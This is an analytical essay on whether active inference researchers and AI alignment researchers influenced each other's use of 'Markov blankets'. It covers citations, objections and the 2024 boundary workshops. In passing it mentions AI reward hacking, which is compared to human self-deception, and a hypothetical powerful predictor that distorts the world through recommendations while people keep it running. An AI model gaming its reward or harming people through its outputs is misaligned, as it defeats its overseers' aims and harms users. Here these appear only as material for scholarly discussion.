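Friston and the alignment researchers could each have taken the term "Markov blanket" directly from Pearl, so the shared term is weak evidence that they learned from one another. Better evidence would be citation in both directions, correct use of the other side's definition, an objection that changed a result, or joint work. Critics such as Biehl count here as part of the active inference group because they argue about Friston's theory in the same journals.

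| Sign of contact | Score for Markov blankets | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Citation in both directions | One direction only | Alignment writers cite Friston and his critics; Beck and Ramstead cite no alignment work |
| Correct use of the other side's definition | Partial | Several alignment writers keep Friston's meaning but leave out the mathematics |
| An objection that changed a result | None known | Demski changed his mind because of Wentworth, another alignment researcher |
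| Joint work | Weak | Two workshops in 2024, with no known joint result on blankets |

### Who cited whom

Alignment researchers were trying to read Friston long before they wrote about boundaries. In a 2018 LessWrong discussion, one participant described questioning Friston after a guest lecture and then spending several days on the papers. The participant wanted to apply the theory to a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines, but found that very few of the papers had concrete examples. Those that did often skipped important steps of the mathematics.

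Readers of Critch's 2022 post had similar complaints. One pointed Critch to Friston's 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*, but warned that it was very unclear and apparently contained serious errors, presumably the ones Biehl and colleagues had found. The reader still thought its division into internal, external, observation and action states was "extra similar" to Critch's, and that Critch had already gone much further. Another reader recommended a study group on the *Active Inference* textbook, which Critch already knew. It is unclear whether Critch followed up either suggestion.

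Demski discussed Friston in one sentence, crediting Bruineberg and colleagues with a competent critique of how Friston uses blankets. He then turned to what he called "unrelated theories" that use blankets for the same purpose, mainly Critch's. Demski's post was about agents that move, and he didn't build on Bruineberg and colleagues' objection to treating a feature of a model as a boundary in the world.

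*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, which Beck and Ramstead released in March 2025, is the best place to look for active inference researchers responding to alignment work. Beck had commented on Demski's post in 2023 and attended a workshop with Demski, Critch and Garrabrant in early 2024. But the paper's 49 references include nothing by Critch, Demski, Garrabrant or Wentworth, and Beck and Ramstead thank only Friston in the acknowledgements.

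Beck and Ramstead discuss the objection that blankets can't follow things that move or exchange matter with their surroundings. They attribute it to Raja and colleagues, to a 2022 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer, and to a 2025 book by the philosopher Kathryn Nave. The attribution seems fair, since those critics had published the objection in the literature Beck and Ramstead were answering. But the paper's tests don't fully resolve Eisenstat's version, so citing Demski would have pointed readers to a problem the paper leaves open.

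### Did the alignment debate prompt Beck's moving blankets?

Beck probably did not get the idea of dynamic blankets from the debate, since his comment on Demski's post already described blankets that move and exchange matter. For dynamic blankets and the modelling method that goes with them, Beck and Ramstead's 2025 paper cites *On Bayesian Mechanics* and a worked example by Sakthivadivel, both published in 2022, before Demski's post.

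The paper cites an older source for the burning fuse, a study of flame structure that Beck published with V. A. Volpert in 2003, twenty years before the exchange with Demski. Friston had also raised candle flames as a problem in 2013. These dates don't show when Beck developed the algorithm. He could have done so partly in response to what he heard from alignment researchers, but there is no public evidence that he did.

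One reference list is also thin evidence about a whole field. A later paper by Philip Wilson, Friston and colleagues, *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), has a subject much closer to alignment. It proposes three criteria for agency in AI systems:

- The system's actions are grounded in beliefs and desires.
- They are coherent, given its model of the world.
- One can trace them causally to its internal states.

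None of the three requires a Markov blanket, so even when active inference researchers asked which AI systems are agents, they did not necessarily use blankets to answer. One co-author, Daniel Polani, had worked with Biehl on representing agents as patterns.

For comparison, a reinforcement learning paper did draw on alignment work. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 paper by Demski and Garrabrant on embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. It defines a boundary for any finite part of a simulated world, such that the present state of the part and its boundary together determine the part's next state.

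In the Game of Life, the boundary of one cell is its eight neighbours. Determining the cell's state two steps ahead requires the 24 cells around it. This kind of boundary is close to Critch's condition of zero infiltration, and both depend on the length of a time step. As with Pearl's blankets, every part of the world has such a boundary, whether or not that part contains an agent.

The comparison suggests that the form of publication may affect whether work is cited or answered. Demski and Garrabrant had written up embedded agency as a paper that others could cite in the usual way, while Critch's definition and Eisenstat's objection appeared as forum posts. Active inference researchers do not ignore criticism in general. Friston's group replied in detail to critics who published in journals, and made real concessions to some of them. Beck and Ramstead, for example, accept that systems with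 the right pattern of influences do not generally have blankets in their steady state, as Biehl and Aguilera had each argued.

### Alignment writers who kept Friston's meaning

Roman Leventov, a LessWrong contributor, probably kept more of Friston's meaning of "Markov blanket" than anyone else in the alignment discussion. In an essay from around the end of 2022, Leventov called almost any conditionally independent system an agent, with internal states that model whatever lies outside its blanket. On this view, the environment is also an agent, whose own environment is the organism. The essay also includes the steady state and the minimising of free energy, so it contains all five elements of Friston's meaning.

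Leventov applied this to AI systems and concluded that neural networks, the chips that run them, and even a series of models such as GPT-2 and its successors all count as agents. On this view, many copies of a network running on different chips count as a single agent because together they meet the criterion of conditional independence. But any collection of variables has a blanket, as Beck pointed out, so one could say the same of a copy of the network together with an unrelated thermostat. Treating the copies as one agent requires some other reason, such as their shared weights.

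A few months later, Leventov relied much less on the general theory. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) defends active inference against the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes without arguing from blankets. Leventov recommends the path version of the theory and asks critics not to judge the theory by earlier work. But Leventov also identifies a gap in the path version. The history of a thing's internal states represents what happens outside it over the same period, whereas a goal is a belief about the future. Leventov concludes that the free energy principle is not by itself a theory of agency, and that active inference is "inspired by" the principle but does not follow from it. If that is right, finding a blanket around a system would not show that it has goals.

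Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, uses active inference extensively but not Markov blankets. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Daniel Filan asked him how an eye differs from a hand if both reduce prediction errors. Kulveit answered that the difference lies "on the boundary". A muscle that only signals its position works like a sense organ, but it begins to act if it can also contract a little when that position differs from the predicted one. He added that real muscles do both. This is a good reason to doubt that a boundary can be divided cleanly into sensory and active parts, which Garrabrant had also doubted when reading Critch. But by "boundary" Kulveit means the place where the body meets the world, and he does not require it to screen anything off.

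Markov blankets might have been useful to Kulveit, because he wants a theory of agents made up of other agents, such as companies or cults. Kirchhoff and colleagues had described organisms as blankets within blankets. Kulveit instead follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and counts something as an agent if attributing goals to it describes its behavior briefly and efficiently, as when we say that a cat is chasing a mouse. He told Filan that a good theory should be able to express claims such as that a cult wants its members to be more cultish. Nested blankets show which states are independent of which others, and it is hard to see how that alone could express such a claim.

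Kulveit also thought that alignment researchers had reinvented ideas from active inference under new names. His examples were descriptions of language models as simulators or predictors, so the remark is not evidence that anyone had reinvented the Markov blanket.

### Goals without the mathematics

In 2026, a fellow at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, published the LessWrong essay that compared agents with rocks. The fellow's mentor was the alignment researcher Richard Ngo. The essay uses Friston's four kinds of state to define a goal as a strong expectation about one's own experience that depends on one's actions. "I will be well fed" is a goal for most people, because they expect it and have to eat to make it true. They are equally sure that they will get hungry if they don't eat, but that is only a belief about consequences.

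The author uses this to explain some kinds of self-deception. A person who expects to be successful might apply to a prestigious university, but a rejection would count against that expectation. The person can avoid the risk by deciding that the university's courses are not very interesting. Applying changes the world through active states, while losing interest changes only internal states. Both can protect the same expectation, and the author compares losing interest to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

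These ideas are reasonable, but they make little use of the blanket. The author leaves out the mathematics of active inference, saying that it makes the theory less clear even to people with the right background. The definition of a goal would be the same if "observations" replaced "sensory states" and "actions" replaced "active states" throughout. The essay also defines a blanket by conditional independence and then restates this as a rule that other variables act only through the blanket, which is the confusion Biehl and colleagues had found in Friston's own work.

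The author considers requiring an agent to exchange a moderate amount of information with its surroundings, with a lower limit to exclude rocks and an upper limit to exclude noise. The author is not satisfied with this because it treats agents as separate units, while people also belong to families, companies and countries that behave somewhat like agents.

A reader who knew Friston's theory disputed the premise that a rock's boundary is sturdier than a person's. Hitting a rock with a hammer destroys its blanket, whereas a person hit with a hammer is injured but still exists. A person's blanket persists because the person acts on the world to keep their own states within a certain range. The reader recommended the 2022 path-integrals paper by Friston's group, which distinguishes several kinds of things that have blankets.

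The example is not quite convincing, since a steel ball would survive more blows than a person. But the reader was right that organisms differ from rocks in how they maintain themselves, since a person's wound heals and a chip in a rock does not. This difference comes from the dynamics and what active states do, so the reply supports Friston's theory as a whole more than using blankets to identify agents.

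edbs, a LessWrong commenter who thinks highly of active inference, had given a different answer in a discussion of the post *Decomposing Agency*. According to edbs, a rock has no interior. Someone who presses on its surface moves the whole rock, so it is "all blanket". A gas has plenty of interior but no lasting boundary, and living things are in between. Another participant replied that one can draw a boundary at the rock's surface, and that what is inside is then independent of what is outside.

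That reply is closer to Friston's 2019 monograph, in which a rock does have internal states. edbs's description would be true of a perfectly rigid body, in which the position of the surface fixes the position of everything inside, but the atoms in a real rock vibrate. edbs did correctly explain the symmetry between agent and environment in Friston's scheme.

There is less evidence that active inference researchers used alignment definitions. The clearest case is Beck's comment to Demski, which addressed the definition Demski gave. No active inference paper is known to have used infiltration or davidad's test of prediction error. Alignment researchers did not agree on a definition either, which is part of the difficulty. Demski suggested that Critch perhaps should not have called his boundaries "directed Markov blankets", because Critch wanted only an approximate separation and a Markov blanket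 requires an exact one.

### Objections and the answers they received

The most technical exchange on blankets between supporters and sceptics of active inference appeared under Byrnes's critique of the free energy principle. Byrnes's own argument did not depend on blankets. He objected that the principle applies by definition to anything that keeps itself intact, so it cannot tell us what a particular organism does. A commenter then raised three further problems:

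- To the commenter's knowledge, nobody had derived Markov blankets for physical systems, even approximately.
- Friston's formula for the flow is only the leading term of an approximation for weak noise, so it is exact only at the most probable state.
- The theory assumes that the environment is in a steady state, which seems hard to reconcile with how nervous systems evolved.

Another participant replied by pointing to Sakthivadivel's paper on the blanket index and quoting Ramstead's summary of it. The reply was relevant, but it repeated Ramstead's stronger version of the result and gave no estimate for any particular system, such as a brain.

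The participant explained that Friston's steady state does not assume thermodynamic equilibrium, as in the heat death of the universe. A system can have a steady distribution while energy keeps flowing through it. This is correct, but it does not address the commenter's worry. Evolution involves lasting change in which states are probable, and a steady distribution rules that out over the period it describes, whether or not the system is at equilibrium. The path version of the theory would have been a better answer because it does not require a steady state.

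The participant did not respond to the objection about weak noise, though it has a fairly simple answer. The formula is exact at every state if one uses the true steady-state distribution and includes a correction where the circulation varies from place to place. The sceptic raised one mistaken objection and two that were not fully answered, and there is no sign that either side changed a result because of these objections.

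A similar thing happened when edbs claimed that one can prove an agent must observe and learn about its environment to persist. Another participant had searched for the mathematics a couple of years earlier and found only one section of one Friston paper. Its example did not obviously generalise, and it was unclear what was being conditioned on. edbs replied with an informal argument and three of Friston's papers, including the one from 2013, which edbs described as "very heuristic, not really a proof".

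Byrnes had a counterexample to claims of this kind, a very simple organism that might evolve in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would need no machinery for learning about them, but it could still regulate its chemistry and reproduce. edbs's argument assumes that environments vary. They usually do, but the conclusion then depends on a fact about environments and does not follow from having a blanket.

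Another participant in the discussion raised a problem that matters more for AI safety. Someone could connect a system that only makes predictions to something that can act on them, for example to recommend content to users. If the system were powerful enough, it might distort the world in harmful ways without any drive to preserve its own boundary, because people would keep it running. edbs agreed that systems which people maintain need not minimise free energy, and preferred to call them tools. edbs thought such tools could be very dangerous, but that the theory would not cover them. This is a large exception for anyone who hoped to recognise dangerous AI systems by their blankets.

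Demski's partial retraction is the one clear case in which an objection changed a published claim about agents and blankets in the alignment discussion. Demski credited Wentworth, not Beck, for the change. A later commenter under Byrnes's critique still linked to Demski's post as proof that blankets do not work as supporters of the free energy principle imagine, even though the title in the link already included Demski's exception.

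### The 2024 workshops

The two groups had their best opportunity to work together at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop from 10 to 12 February 2024. The workshop's announcement called for people with experience of "active inference and Markov blankets", among other approaches. Shortly before the workshop, in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin questioned davidad about his aims.

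Lakin lists thirteen workshop participants, including Critch, Demski, Garrabrant and davidad from alignment, and Jeff Beck and Manuel Baltieri from the active inference literature. Beck thought that blankets could define objects. Baltieri had written *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* with Bruineberg and others, and Demski had cited that paper against Friston. The alignment researchers could therefore hear both a defence and a criticism of Friston's use of the term from people who knew it well. The workshop is not known to have produced a joint paper on blankets, and it is unclear whether anyone there changed their mind about them.

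Baltieri then helped Lakin and Evan Miyazono organise the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop in April, the clearest case of joint work between the two groups. Few people attended both workshops. According to the organisers' summary, about 40% of the April attendees were closest to artificial life and another 40% to applied category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Martin Biehl, who had criticised Friston's 2013 proof and had described Eisenstat's problem years before Eisenstat did, gave a talk on the first day.

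Blankets are not among the topics in that summary. A talk by Nathaniel Virgo on control theory changed the direction of the meeting, and one group spent much of the remaining time finding formal definitions for the terms he had used. Another group tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. There was also a proposal to track gliders, the moving patterns that caused trouble for Critch's definition, as systems with several possible futures. This is close to Biehl's earlier work on patterns that occupy different places in different histories, but the summary doesn't connect it to Demski's post. The organisers noted that further work in this direction might diverge significantly from Critch's four-way division.

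Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3* describes a discussion group that considered two ways to identify boundaries, either by finding Markov blankets from correlations or by describing boundaries so that people could understand and respect them. The group listed possible uses in software, video games, computer security and biology. Foresight had also helped fund the February workshop. Kulveit's group runs events for people who work on both active inference and alignment, but his account of them does not mention blankets.

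Topos Institute, a centre for applied category theory in Berkeley, sent many researchers to the April workshop. In September 2024 it held its own meeting to state the principles of active inference in the language of category theory (Topos Institute, *ACT2Infer*, 2024). The topics ranged from toy models to governance and identity. Two participants, Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu, had also attended the February workshop.

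Libkind's main conceptual result in *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer* (2024) is an account of active inference in terms of polynomial functors. A polynomial functor can describe a system's interface by listing the outputs the system can produce and, for each output, the inputs it could then receive. This separates action from perception, as Friston's blanket does, but it needs no probabilities and does not require the interface to screen off the inside from the outside. It also takes the interface as given, so anyone looking for a person's boundary in physical data would still have to decide where the interface is.
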